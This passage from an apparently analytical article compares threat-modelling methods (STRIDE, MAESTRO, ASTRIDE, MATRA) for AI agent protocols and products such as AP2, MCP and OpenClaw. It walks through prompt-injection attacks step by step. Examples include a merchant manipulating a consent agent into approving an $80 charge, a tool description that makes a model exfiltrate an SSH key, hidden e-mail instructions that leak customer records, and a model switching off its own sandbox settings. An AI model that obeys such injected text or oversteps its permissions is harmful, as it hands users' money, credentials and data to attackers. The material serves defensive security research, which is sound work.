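One person had produced the original scores, so Aviv and colleagues recruited eight people, four from universities and four from industry, to test how much the ratings depend on the rater. Each rated 15 threats from a sample of 25, filling in the CVSS measures and agent properties without calculating a score or choosing a band. Their answers led to the original band in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

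That is good agreement, although the bands are wide. Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9, so two raters can differ on several properties and still agree on the band. In the study, Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.98 out of 1. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The scores are probably repeatable, and more stable than those for the network monitor. The exercise didn't test whether a higher score means a more dangerous threat.

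### A $50 limit and an $80 authorisation

Aviv and colleagues built five demonstrations that together cover all eight High threats. In the one that best shows the weakness before signing, a merchant wants permission to charge more than the user intended. The user asks for one camera costing no more than $50 and leaves the purchase to several agents acting on their behalf. One of these, the consent agent, compares the draft mandates with the user's request. Its original instructions require it to raise an alarm if the amount is too high or a restriction is missing.

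The attack then goes as follows:

1. A software update rewrites the consent agent's instructions. It may now accept a departure from the request if the circumstances seem to justify it. The merchant can take advantage of this change without having caused it.
2. The merchant's listing claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the checkout will settle who receives the money.
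3. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The shopping agent copies the range into the mandate. With no payee to copy, it leaves that restriction out.
4. The consent agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alarm.
5. The trusted surface shows the user a camera expected to cost $50, with the $80 ceiling and the open payee presented as headroom for the checkout. The user approves.
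6. The merchant issues a checkout for the same camera at $80. The shopping agent signs it, and every check passes because $80 is within the signed limit.

The merchant needed all three of the loosened instructions, the false explanation and the incomplete quote for the attack to work, but nobody had to forge a signature or break into anything.

The user saw the $80 ceiling, so the attack also depends on misleading a person. Aviv and colleagues report no trial with real users, and some users would presumably have objected.

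STRIDE's categories would be of little help here, for the same reasons as with the hostile invoice. An attack tree might do better. Overcharging is an obvious goal for a dishonest merchant, and an analyst who wrote "charge more than the customer agreed to" at the top of a tree would soon ask where the agent gets its limit.

The proposed defences keep the important decisions away from the language model. Ordinary code would enforce the rule about raising an alarm. A merchant's text could state a price but could not be used to justify a higher maximum. The trusted surface would show the exact maximum, display a clear notice if any payee is allowed, and reject a maximum above the user's limit. That last check would stop this attack because the maximum of 80 exceeds the user's limit of 50.

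It does require the trusted surface to know that the limit was $50. The user gave the shopping agent that limit in ordinary language, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent turns a request into a task. If the trusted surface took the figure from the agent, an attacker who could mislead the agent about the mandate might also mislead it about the limit. It would be safer for the user to enter the limit directly on the trusted surface.

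### How much the other attacks depend on agents

The other four demonstrations cover five of the High threats.

| High threats | What the attacker does | In STRIDE's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-server tool confusion and caller role confusion | A competitor runs a tool with nearly the same name as the real one, learns the details of live transactions, and uses them to call functions reserved for others | Spoofing, information disclosure and elevation of privilege |
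| Multi-tenant isolation failure | A merchant retrieves a rival's customer's payment token from a shared store that doesn't check who is asking | Information disclosure |
| A2A extension downgrade | An attacker gets the shopping agent to accept a lookalike address and fall back on an older, weaker version of AP2 | Spoofing |
| Risk-data poisoning | A fraudster with a stolen card number writes a low risk score into an unsigned field, and so avoids an extra identity check | Tampering |

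Each of these would work much the same way against conventional software. The shared store fails to check permissions, the downgrade relies on loose matching of an address, and the payment companies trust a number that the customer's program supplies. A competent STRIDE analyst with a good diagram should be able to find all of them. Only the three threats in the camera attack clearly depend on how a language model reads text.

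The demonstrations also took place on the researchers' own system, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed to test. Each attack works only if a deployment has particular weaknesses, which the paper lists, and the paper gives no success rates. The demonstrations show that these failures are possible under AP2's rules, but it is unknown how often real companies will make the mistakes that allow them. Debi, Zhu and Gupta, whose work Aviv and colleagues cite, provide some independent support for the general point. They used malicious content to make a shopping agent built in the style of AP2's first version change its product rankings and leak user data, despite the signed mandates.

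### Looking for the threats in code

Aviv and colleagues turned their catalogue into a scanner for companies that implement AP2. It reads the source code, works out the architecture, selects the threats that apply and runs three kinds of check. A conventional program inspects code and settings, a language model looks for mismatches in how the different roles describe the same transaction, and a language model attacks a temporary copy of the system.

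The test covered 18 weaknesses planted across four architectures, with a threat counted twice if it appeared in two of them. The full scanner found 14, or 78%. It found all six on the shared tool server, four of five with separate tool servers, three of five with multiple agents, and one of two in the marketplace. The conventional code inspection alone found 10.

The scanner found 14 of the 18 weaknesses. The four it missed were all among the nine in the semantic manipulation family. One was context poisoning in the multi-agent architecture, the kind of deployment in which the camera attack took place, although the scanner did detect context poisoning in the marketplace and on the shared server.

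There were few cases, and the people who built the scanner planted all of them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. The study also gives no false-alarm rate. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a program can detect that a lookup ignores the caller's identity, but it is much harder to judge from code whether a sentence in a product listing will sway a model.

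### Five runs of STRIDE GPT

The STRIDE threats in the comparison came from STRIDE GPT, a program by Matthew Adams that takes a description of a system and has a language model list threats under STRIDE's six headings. Aviv and colleagues ran version 0.18.0 once for each of the five architectures, with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 as the language model.

Each run received the same account of AP2's roles, signed records, security properties and transaction phases, and only the description of the architecture changed. To avoid giving away the answers, they removed MAESTRO's terminology, the names and numbers of the catalogued threats, the mechanisms behind them, examples, and any hint of how many threats to expect. They kept their own definitions of the phases and security properties, which they had also used to build the catalogue, and they acknowledge that this may have increased the overlap.

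The five runs produced 124 entries, 28 for the marketplace and 24 for each of the others. A different model, GPT-5.5, then acted as judge. It took one catalogued threat at a time, compared it with all 124 entries and gave one of three verdicts:

- **Full**: the entries, alone or together, covered the affected component, what goes wrong, the effect on security and any relevant conditions of the architecture.
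- **Partial**: they covered the central failure and its effect but missed or generalised at least one detail specific to AP2.
- **None**: nobody could derive the threat from the entries.

The judge gave 32 of the 48 threats a Full or Partial verdict. Aviv and colleagues checked these by hand and changed one from Full to Partial. This left STRIDE GPT with 19 threats covered fully and 13 partly, or 66.7% of the total.

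| Family | Full | Partial | Missed | Covered fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 60% |
| Authority spoofing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 89% |
| Supply chain and trust roots | 5 | 4 | 4 | 69% |
| State binding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| Accountability | 2 | 1 | 4 | 43% |
| All | 19 | 13 | 16 | 67% |

The 66.7% figure includes Partial verdicts, so how good it is depends on how useful a partial match is. Full matches alone make up 39.6%. A partial match may be enough for a team at the design stage. For example, an entry on how tool results could distort a mandate would lead the team to examine the pricing tool, even if the entry didn't mention the missing payee.

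### What it missed

The study gives only the number of missed threats in each family, not their names, so STRIDE GPT could have missed anywhere from none to all of the eight High threats. If the 16 misses were spread at random, about three would be High.

STRIDE GPT should have been able to find at least one of the eight, risk-data poisoning. Its documentation includes a sample report on a fictional payments service, and one of the tampering threats in that report is that the service takes the payment amount from a field the customer controls and never checks it against the order. Risk-data poisoning exploits the same kind of mistake.

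Attacks on language models don't appear to be STRIDE's main weakness, because most of the misses were outside the semantic family. STRIDE GPT missed 4 of the 10 semantic threats (40%) and 12 of the other 38 (32%), and a different verdict on one semantic threat would remove the gap. It did worst on accountability, missing 4 of 7 threats, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories. The accountability family includes a lack of records of who approved what, which an analyst should think of when considering repudiation.

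Some of the 16 misses may therefore have little to do with STRIDE's categories. A program can overlook items on a checklist, as Scandariato and colleagues' students did. Other accountability threats do fit STRIDE poorly. For example, a legal duty to delete data can destroy the evidence for a dispute without any action by an attacker.

The number of misses is also somewhat uncertain, because no one on the research team reviewed the judge's None verdicts. Two outside specialists assessed whether each of the 16 missed threats was a genuine threat to AP2 and distinct from the ones STRIDE GPT had matched. They agreed on 15 and settled the last one between them, so all 16 count as real and separate. They worked from the catalogue and the AP2 documentation, without STRIDE GPT's output, so they couldn't have noticed a match that the judge had overlooked. The human checks could therefore lower the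 total of 32 matched threats but not raise it.

All 124 of STRIDE GPT's entries matched at least one of the 48 threats in the catalogue. This is the study's best evidence for the MAESTRO-based analysis, because a catalogue with large gaps would probably have left some entries unmatched. But the evidence is weaker than it seems because the matching was loose. A single entry could match several threats, and a general warning about stolen keys or forged messages would nearly always match something in a catalogue of that size.

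### Did MAESTRO make the difference?

The comparison scored both methods against the MAESTRO-based catalogue, so MAESTRO got 48 out of 48 by definition and STRIDE GPT could not score higher. An independent list of threats, perhaps drawn from attacks on working systems, would have avoided this.

The two analyses also differed in effort. A team of researchers studied the protocol, distinguished five architectures and wrote the catalogue, while STRIDE GPT made five automated passes over a written description. If the same researchers had spent as much time on data-flow diagrams and STRIDE, they might have found most of the 16 extra threats, or different ones. The study shows that a careful human analysis using MAESTRO went further than a quick automated one using STRIDE, but it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people.

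There was also only one run per architecture, so the variation between runs is unknown. A second set might have covered 28 of the threats, or 38. Pooling several runs would probably have raised the number covered, since each run could add threats that the others missed.

STRIDE GPT may not have been a purely conventional baseline. According to its release notes, version 0.15 added a setting for AI agents, which brings in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The same release added a search for risky patterns that Adams describes as "MAESTRO-inspired", and a search for chains of attacks across layers. Aviv and colleagues rejected the official MAESTRO Analyzer as a comparison because it used the same framework as their catalogue, but they don't say whether STRIDE GPT's agent setting was on. If it was, the tool could have supplied some of the ideas that the researchers had removed from their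 inputs, and unaided STRIDE would have covered less than 66.7%. Repeating the five runs with the agent setting on and off would show how much those additions contribute.

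## The Model Context Protocol: what STRIDE can classify and what it fails to suggest

STRIDE GPT's agent setting follows a common view among security researchers that threat modellers should keep STRIDE and add what it lacks. Engineers already know the six categories, diagramming tools support them, and an agent can still suffer every conventional attack. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reinterprets each category for systems built on language models. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), a design for secure communication between agents, adds a row for "emergent threats", such as agents colluding in a group. *MCP-38* leaves the categories unchanged and classifies 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol under them.

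The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a good test of this view. Agents use it to find and call tools, and unlike conventional software, they choose between tools by reading plain-language descriptions.

### How a model chooses a tool

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 so that any AI application could use any tool through the same interface. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. Inside the host, a client keeps a connection to each server, a program that offers one or more tools. When they connect, the server sends the client a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the inputs the tool expects and can explain each one in words. The host gives the whole list to the model. When the user asks for something, the model picks a tool by its description and writes a call. The client passes the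 call to the server, which sends back a result.

In MCP, a tool's description affects which code runs and with what inputs, whereas a function's description in conventional programming is documentation that has no effect on how the program runs. Anyone who can write a tool's description can steer the agent without touching the code, and the protocol doesn't restrict or check the text. *MCP-38* calls these description fields the "semantic attack surface".

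Five of the seven clients tested in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) didn't check the text either. They did no static validation, meaning that they passed tool descriptions to the model without inspecting them. (Ken Huang, who created MAESTRO, is not a co-author of the paper.) Six of the clients used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the attacks succeeded on some and failed on others, so some of the protection has to come from ordinary code in the client.

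Two of the clients, Claude Desktop and Cline, ask the user to approve each call, but the user must scroll sideways to read a long input in full. In the researchers' demonstration, stolen credentials were in an input called "sidenote", beyond the visible part of the window.

### Where the 38 threats came from

The three researchers behind *MCP-38*, which appeared in March 2026, worked in four steps:

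1. They divided MCP into four surfaces: the user's approval screens, the client, the messages, and the server. For each, they considered what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust, and how that would affect the model's decisions or the system's integrity.
2. They compared the candidate threats with OWASP's two Top 10 lists, ATT&CK and earlier work on MCP. They merged duplicates and split threats that needed different countermeasures.
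3. They dropped any candidate without documented evidence that somebody had carried it out, in a laboratory or in a real attack.
4. They sorted the remaining 38 into five groups by the kind of countermeasure required.

The third step was less strict than it sounds. The summary table's only source for approval fatigue, where a user stops reading requests before approving them, is OWASP's Top 10 for agents, which lists risks rather than recorded attacks. Some of the 38 items describe a missing safeguard, such as an audit trail.

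*MCP-38* then compares itself with existing frameworks. It rates both OWASP lists as covering MCP partially, ATT&CK indirectly, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework not at all. Poisoned tool descriptions, for example, would have to go under ATT&CK's "Supply Chain Compromise", although the mechanism is different. General lists predictably do worse than a list written for MCP, but the paper overstates the gap. It says that three of its threats have no OWASP equivalent, yet its cross-reference table places all three under OWASP's supply-chain entries.

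That comparison does not include STRIDE, which the researchers use only to label the finished list of 38 threats. Each threat has at least one STRIDE category, and 15 have two or three. Tampering appears 16 times, information disclosure 12, elevation of privilege 11, spoofing 9, denial of service 4 and repudiation 3.

### A poisoned description

One example in *MCP-38* is a weather tool whose schema asks for a location. An attacker adds an instruction to the input's description, telling the model to read the user's private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and append its contents to the location before calling the tool. When the user asks whether it will rain in Leeds, the model reads the key with a file tool it is allowed to use, then sends "Leeds" and the key to the weather server. The server records the key and returns a forecast.

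*MCP-38* classifies this as tampering. An analyst who starts from that category would ask whether somebody could alter the description on its way from server to client. Encryption and a digital signature would prevent that, but they would not stop this attack because, as with the hostile invoice, nobody has altered the text. The server's owner wrote the malicious description and would be willing to sign it.

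Information disclosure describes the harm better, but it would probably lead the analyst to the key file, which only programs running as the user can read, and the agent is one of them. To find the attack, she has to consider what the model might do after reading a description, and neither category suggests this.

*MCP-38* recommends removing imperative verbs and known injection phrases from tool descriptions before the model sees them. This would catch crude attacks, but it would also remove legitimate instructions from honest descriptions, such as "use this tool for dates after 2020". An attacker can also avoid imperatives by writing that a valid location consists of a city followed by the contents of the key file. A client rule that stopped a private key from leaving the computer without the user's consent would be safer, because it wouldn't depend on the description's wording.

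### A tool that changes after approval

In a "rug pull", a tool is harmless until people trust it and then becomes malicious. *MCP-38* describes a developer who installs a calculator after reviewing its harmless description. Six months later, an attacker takes over the maintainer's account and adds an instruction to the description to steal the developer's cloud credentials. The client fetches the new description the next time it connects, and the developer, who has already approved the tool, sees no warning.

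*MCP-38* classifies this as tampering and repudiation. Repudiation presumably applies because MCP keeps no record of earlier descriptions, so the server's owner could deny the change. Tampering fits much better here than it did for the weather tool, because someone has altered what the developer approved.

This time the category also leads to a useful countermeasure. An analyst who considers how someone might alter an approved description will soon want a way to detect changes. The client can store a hash of the description at approval and ask for approval again if the hash no longer matches. Programmers have long known this problem as a gap between the time of checking and the time of use. However, the analyst has to consider more than one point in time, which a data-flow diagram doesn't encourage.

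The hash covers only what the client receives. If the attacker leaves the description alone and changes the server's code to copy every calculation, the hash still matches. *MCP-38* therefore also recommends signing the code and watching for changes in behaviour.

### Classification and elicitation

An analyst who knows about both attacks can classify them as Tampering, but the category is much more likely to make her think of the rug pull. A category can be good for classifying known threats but poor for elicitation, which means finding unknown ones.

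Packt's *STRIDE*, a chapter from Shostack's textbook, explains that STRIDE's designers wanted to help developers identify the attacks that software tends to experience. Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007) presents the table of elements and categories as part of teaching people to derive threats from a diagram. The categories therefore work partly by reminding people of familiar attacks, and when STRIDE was created in 1999, nobody had seen a program follow instructions in its documentation.

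Recent papers often use STRIDE to classify threats and describe the result as discovery. Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that their STRIDE analysis "reveals" tool poisoning as the most prevalent and impactful client-side weakness. But tool poisoning was already on the earlier lists, including OWASP's, from which they took most of their 57 threats. Their method section explains that they then assigned each threat a category.

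The two MCP papers also disagree about where threats belong.

| Threat | *MCP-38* | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool description | Tampering | Tampering |
| Rug pull | Tampering, repudiation | Tampering |
| Prompt injection | Information disclosure | Tampering |
| Tool with a lookalike name | Spoofing, elevation of privilege | Tampering, with a very similar entry under spoofing |
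| Reading files outside the permitted folder | Information disclosure | Tampering |
| Confused deputy | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Elevation of privilege |

The disagreements arise partly because some labels describe how an attack works and others describe its effect. The categories are also loose. Huang and colleagues class overreliance, which they define as blind trust in a model's output, as tampering, although it can occur without any. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that data poisoning can also be classed as tampering, even where a method's own list doesn't mention it. Because the six categories can be interpreted so broadly, the fact that all 38 MCP threats fit them is very weak evidence of how many an analyst would have found by starting from the categories.

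The *MCP-38* team built *MCPThreatHive*, which collects reports of MCP threats from news feeds, web searches and vulnerability databases. A language model assigns each report a number from the list of 38 threats and a STRIDE category, and a lookup table adds the OWASP entries. A company could still use the STRIDE labels to send spoofing problems to the team that manages logins, for instance. But the program builds its search queries from the same 38 threats, so it is better suited to finding new examples of known attacks than new kinds of attack.

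*MCPThreatHive* also gives each threat a risk score, which it multiplies by 1.2 if the attack works on the model's reasoning. Direct prompt injection scores 0.855 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying that by 1.2 and converting it to a 10-point scale gives 10.26, which the program caps at 10 and rates Critical. A conventional attack with identical ratings would score 8.55, which is rated High. As with the scores for AP2, the formula gives agent-specific threats higher scores before anyone has compared the damage.

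No one has directly tested the opposite claim, that STRIDE can't elicit MCP's threats. The question in *MCP-38*'s first step is close to STRIDE, since forging resembles spoofing, injecting resembles tampering, and exhausting resembles denial of service. *MCP-38* adds the effect on the model's decisions, which is the part of the question most likely to suggest a poisoned description. A STRIDE analyst could add that part to her checklist in one sentence.

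A proper test would give analysts MCP's specification and a diagram, assign some of them STRIDE and others the extended question, and count the threats each group found. This test would be hard to run now because most security specialists have heard of tool poisoning. The same problem affects the STRIDE GPT result for AP2, since the language model's training data may have described such attacks.

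### ASTRIDE's seventh category

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The category includes prompt injection, context poisoning (planting hostile content in an agent's memory or working text), unsafe use of tools, and "reasoning subversion" (corrupting how an agent reaches decisions).

In practice, category A is a short threat catalogue attached to STRIDE, because its examples help analysts find threats more than the letter does. The question "Could an agent-specific attack happen here?" only helps someone who already knows what such attacks look like, whereas "Could text in this memory change what the agent does next week?" would help someone who had never heard of memory poisoning.

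ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. A user submits a picture of the system, such as a data-flow diagram. Three vision-language models, which can read images as well as text, each list threats. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that reasons in text, then compares the lists and writes one threat model with countermeasures. The instructions given to gpt-oss name the four agent-specific attacks.

To train the vision models, Bandara and colleagues automatically generated about 1,200 diagrams, each labelled with its components, threats and countermeasures. They used roughly 800 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing.

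To evaluate the models, the researchers first tracked their loss, a measure of how far their output is from the expected answer. Loss was up to three times as high on the validation diagrams as on the training diagrams, and the researchers acknowledge signs of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. They then compared some outputs from before and after training. One model at first found only prompt injection in an agent's prompt processor, but after training it also reported context poisoning in the reasoning component and unsafe tool use in the component that runs tools.

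Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification but give no accuracy figure. They set aside about 200 diagrams for testing but don't report how many of the labelled threats the models found or how many false ones the models added. They also didn't compare ASTRIDE with ordinary STRIDE, so the benefit of category A is unknown.

The researchers also did not test ASTRIDE on vulnerabilities that nobody had labelled. The training teaches the models to reproduce labels, and the threats in the published examples all belong to the four kinds named in the instructions. A model could do well on such examples by learning that a box marked "memory" goes with context poisoning. That might help a busy team, as a checklist does, but it only classifies the boxes in a diagram. To test elicitation, the researchers could take diagrams of real agents in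 which a new kind of flaw was later discovered, and check whether ASTRIDE flags it with and without category A.

### What TITO's labels added

The TITO code scanner is a more practical example of why to go beyond STRIDE. Its developer, Steven Leath, says the STRIDE-based labels missed the path from a user's message through a model's tool call to a database query, and that MAESTRO labels revealed it. Leath wrote the Cloud Security Alliance account, published in February 2026, with Ken Huang, who created MAESTRO and therefore had an interest in the result.

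The path matters because parameterised queries, the usual fix for SQL injection, don't stop a manipulated model from making a valid query for somebody else's records. A team that saw only the SQL injection label could fix the code and think the agent was secure.

Leath and Huang describe a TITO scan of an assistant that could run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. The scan took about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. One threat was a route from the user's message to the model, and from the model's reply to all five tools, with no permission check. The assistant also saved its conversations, so a single successful injection could affect later sessions.

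The flaw is serious and the finding is useful, but the scan doesn't show that MAESTRO was responsible for finding it. The command turned on MAESTRO labels, ATT&CK labels and attack-path analysis together, and Leath and Huang report no run with only the MAESTRO labels turned off. Leathal1's *TITO*, the project's page on Leath's GitHub account, lists attack-path analysis as a separate feature that joins individual findings into a route. In its example, TITO found a four-step path in a payments platform, from a public address through message queues to the payment database. The page mentions no language model on that path.

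The labels also differ from MAESTRO's. On the project page, layer 4 covers tools and integrations and layer 5 covers communication between agents, whereas Huang's original layers 4 and 5 cover infrastructure and monitoring.

Taint analysis, a long-established technique, could probably have found the same path. It marks data from outside the program as untrusted, follows it through the code and raises an alarm if it reaches a dangerous operation. A conventional analyser may lose the mark when the program sends a prompt to the model's provider, because it may treat the reply as new data. An extra rule that marks the reply as untrusted whenever anything in the prompt is untrusted would fix that. The mark would then pass from the user's message to the tool call and on to the database query.

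MAESTRO may well have prompted Leath to think of that rule. If it did, it deserves credit for helping with elicitation, even though the scanner needs only the rule and not the seven layers.

The rule would also produce many alarms, since nearly everything an assistant does follows from something a user typed. Leath and Huang report that their own scanner similarly found critical problems in every agent that had access to tools. Developers would need further rules to separate dangerous tool calls from routine ones, perhaps based on whose data the call reads and where it sends the result.

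The missing comparison would be easy to make because TITO's static analysis is free and open source. Anyone could scan the same agent with attack-path analysis on and the MAESTRO labels off, then check whether the path to the database still appeared.

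## OpenClaw: modelling the attack surface of a personal assistant with MATRA

MATRA, short for Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment, starts from what a system's owner stands to lose and works back to the attacks that could cause the loss. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Ken Huang had applied MAESTRO's layers to the same product three months earlier, which allows a direct comparison of the two starting points.

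### An assistant with its user's powers

OpenClaw runs on its user's computer. The user sends it requests through a messaging app such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and a language model carries them out by running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages. A central program, the gateway, connects the messaging apps, the model and the tools. Users can add "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts, and many get them from a public registry called ClawHub.

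Peter Steinberger released the program in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it became OpenClaw in January 2026 after a trademark dispute. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of developers' interest.

Security researchers were interested too, because whoever controls the assistant can do roughly what its user can. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw typically has the same privileges as the user, and that by default its main session doesn't run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, researchers filed 470 advisories describing security flaws in OpenClaw.

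Malicious skills were another problem. Researchers found more than 1,000 on ClawHub, according to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026). Suwansathit and colleagues describe one that posed as a tool for Yahoo Finance. Its instructions led the assistant to tell the user to install an extra program, which was malware. OpenClaw's restrictions on commands made no difference, because the user, not the assistant, ran the program.

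### From assets to attack trees

In the first of MATRA's four stages, the analyst collects design documents, source code and settings, draws a data-flow diagram and lists the assets. In the case study, a hypothetical developer runs an online booking service alone. He instructs OpenClaw through Telegram, and a plug-in lets it answer customers' support e-mails. It can also query the live database, which the website and payment system share. The seven assets are his API credentials, messaging accounts, working files, the assistant's memory, the assistant itself, the database and his customers. Customers are included because an attacker could use the assistant to send them convincing phishing messages.

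In the second stage, the analyst chooses attackers who have a motive and a way in. Van hamme and colleagues choose a malicious customer with low technical capability, an opportunistic outsider with low to moderate capability, and a competitor with moderate capability, and they add accidents as a fourth source of harm. For each asset, the owner then rates the harm to the business from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high.

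These ratings produce nine harmful scenarios. Eight have a high impact: stolen API keys, leaked source code, stolen customer records, unauthorised messages, phishing of customers, corrupted bookings, a disrupted booking service and weakened security settings. The ninth, a poisoned memory, has a moderate impact.

The third stage turns each scenario into an attack tree, with the harm at the top and two objectives below it, both necessary. Each objective branches into techniques from OWASP's, MITRE's and other catalogues, and each technique branches into the places in this system where it could work. In the trees for deliberate attacks, the first objective is always to manipulate the model. The second depends on the harm, and might be to get data out, carry out an unauthorised action or use up resources.

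The fourth stage rates the risk. For each route, the analyst compares the attacker's capability with the skill required, estimates the chance of success against existing controls, and combines the two in a table. An attacker will take the easiest route to each objective but must achieve them all, so the calculation is:

Likelihood of scenario = the lowest, across objectives, of the highest likelihood among the routes to each

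Risk = likelihood × impact

Low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, so the risk score runs from 1 to 9. Scoring only the easiest route can understate the danger. If three independent routes each had a 30% chance of working, the attacker would have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of succeeding by at least one. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend looking at the full set of routes as well as the score.

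Most of MATRA is conventional. Its procedure is inspired by NIST's general guide to risk assessment, and the diagram and the tree are both older than AI agents. The parts specific to agents are the manipulation objective, the techniques in the catalogues, and model error as a cause of harm even without an attacker. MATRA therefore supports the view that teams can keep a general method and add content specific to agents.

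### A support e-mail that steals customer records

In the scenario that Van hamme and colleagues describe most fully, a malicious customer wants other customers' personal details. He sends a support e-mail with an attachment containing hidden instructions. When OpenClaw reads the attachment, the model follows the instructions, queries the database and sends the records out. The attacker needs little technical knowledge, and he has a legitimate way to reach the assistant because its job includes reading customers' e-mails.

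The first objective, manipulating the model, has a high likelihood, and none of the controls in the study changes that. An attacker can reach the second objective by several routes. The table shows each route's chance of working under three sets of controls and the resulting risk for the whole scenario.

| How the records leave | Default settings | Sandbox with no network | Sandbox, e-mail allow-list and output filter |
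|---|---|---|---|
| A shell command sends them to a website | High | Low | Low |
| The assistant e-mails them | High | High | Low |
| Telegram automatically fetches an image whose address contains them | High | High | Low |
| The developer clicks a link whose address contains them | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Risk of the scenario** | **Very high (9)** | **Very high (9)** | **Moderate (3)** |

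The sandbox blocks the shell command, but the score stays at 9 because OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the container. A team that assumed sandboxing made the assistant safe would miss this, but the tree makes it easy to see. The last column adds a list of permitted e-mail recipients and a filter that removes suspicious addresses from the assistant's replies. These controls reduce the likelihood to low and the risk to 1 × 3 = 3.

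The last column looks too optimistic, though. Van hamme and colleagues note that OpenClaw's browser also runs outside the container. A manipulated assistant could open an attacker's web page with the records in the address, and neither the e-mail list nor the filter on replies would stop it. In the middle column, a container with no network normally couldn't reach the database, which would block the developer's own queries as well as the theft. That rating makes sense only if the developer has left some other connection to the database open.

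The final score also depends on the skill rating given to getting the records out. MATRA's tables treat a low-capability attacker as a good match for a task that needs little skill, and they rate a good match as at least moderately likely to succeed, however strong the control. The score is therefore 3 only if getting the records out takes moderate skill. If it takes little skill, the score is 2 × 3 = 6, which is high. The lower skill rating seems at least as reasonable, because the attacker only has to add another sentence or two to the hidden instructions.

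### Risks to the database

An attack can also target the same database's availability. A competitor hides an instruction in a web page that the developer has asked OpenClaw to research. The model runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking, and the database becomes too busy to serve customers. With 100,000 bookings, the query would produce 10 billion rows.

The default risk is 9. Van hamme and colleagues say that time limits on queries, cost checks and a cap on connections reduce it to 3. However, for a competitor of moderate capability, their tables give 3 only if writing the query requires high skill, and their example query is one line of SQL.

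The third detailed scenario has no attacker. The developer asks OpenClaw to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the model omits the condition about payment. It cancels every old booking, including paid ones, and the payment system tries to issue refunds. The likelihood is moderate and the impact is high, which gives a risk of 6. Giving the assistant a read-only database account lowers the risk to 3.

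That control would also stop OpenClaw from doing what the developer asked. The study also mentions a more practical alternative, which is to have him confirm each change before it becomes permanent. A read-only account would offer little protection against a deliberate attack if the assistant could still read the file with the full database credentials, which in this case study is in its working folder.

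The score of 6 uses the impact rating for deliberate corruption of the database, although the scenario is an accident. The owner rated the impact of accidental corruption as moderate and that of deliberate corruption as high, and MATRA assigns each scenario the highest impact from any source. With the owner's rating for accidents, the risk would be 2 × 2 = 4 before the control and 1 × 2 = 2 after it.

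### What has happened on running systems

Van hamme and colleagues ran no attacks, so their scores are expert judgements about a hypothetical business. Other researchers have demonstrated parts of the scenarios on real copies of OpenClaw.

One is the leak through Telegram. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that many messaging apps automatically fetch a link to show a preview. If a manipulated assistant replies with a link that contains private data, the preview request sends the data to the attacker before the user clicks anything. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw's default Telegram settings allowed this, and that turning off link previews stopped it. This confirms the route that survived the sandbox. It also suggests that MATRA's moderate rating for ordinary links is too low, because the developer doesn't have to click when previews are on. Willison (2024)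 had already described the technique for Slack and Discord in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*.

Published flaws also match the scenario of weakened security settings. OpenClaw was supposed to prevent the model from changing settings that only the user should control. OSV's *Gateway Config Mutation Guard Bypass via Agent Tool Access* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that versions before 2026.4.20 left several of these settings unprotected, including the sandbox policy. A manipulated model with access to the gateway's settings tool could have turned off its own restrictions. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) attributes a related flaw to the developers keeping a list of forbidden settings by hand and updating it more slowly than OpenClaw gained new settings.

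Other serious flaws did not require manipulating the model. In January, OpenClaw fixed one that let an attacker take over if the user clicked a crafted link. The link could make OpenClaw's control page send its login token to the attacker's server (The Hacker News, 2026). According to GitLab's advisory database, the attacker could then change the sandbox settings and run commands, even if the gateway accepted connections only from the user's own computer.

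Oasis Security demonstrated a similar takeover in February. When the developer visited a malicious website, a script on the page connected to the gateway on his computer, a type of connection that browsers allow. The script then guessed the gateway's password, making hundreds of attempts per second. OpenClaw normally limited failed attempts, but it exempted connections from the same computer. It also approved new devices connecting from that computer without asking the user. This gave the attacker full control of the assistant. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours.

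MATRA's trees for the booking service don't cover these two attacks, because every deliberate attack in them begins by manipulating the model. The trees include harms such as stolen keys and leaked files, but not a route to them through the gateway's login. The e-mail allow-list and the output filter wouldn't have stopped either attack, so a developer with an unpatched gateway could have reached a score of 3 for customer records and still lost them to an attack from a web page.

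### Where Huang's layers lead

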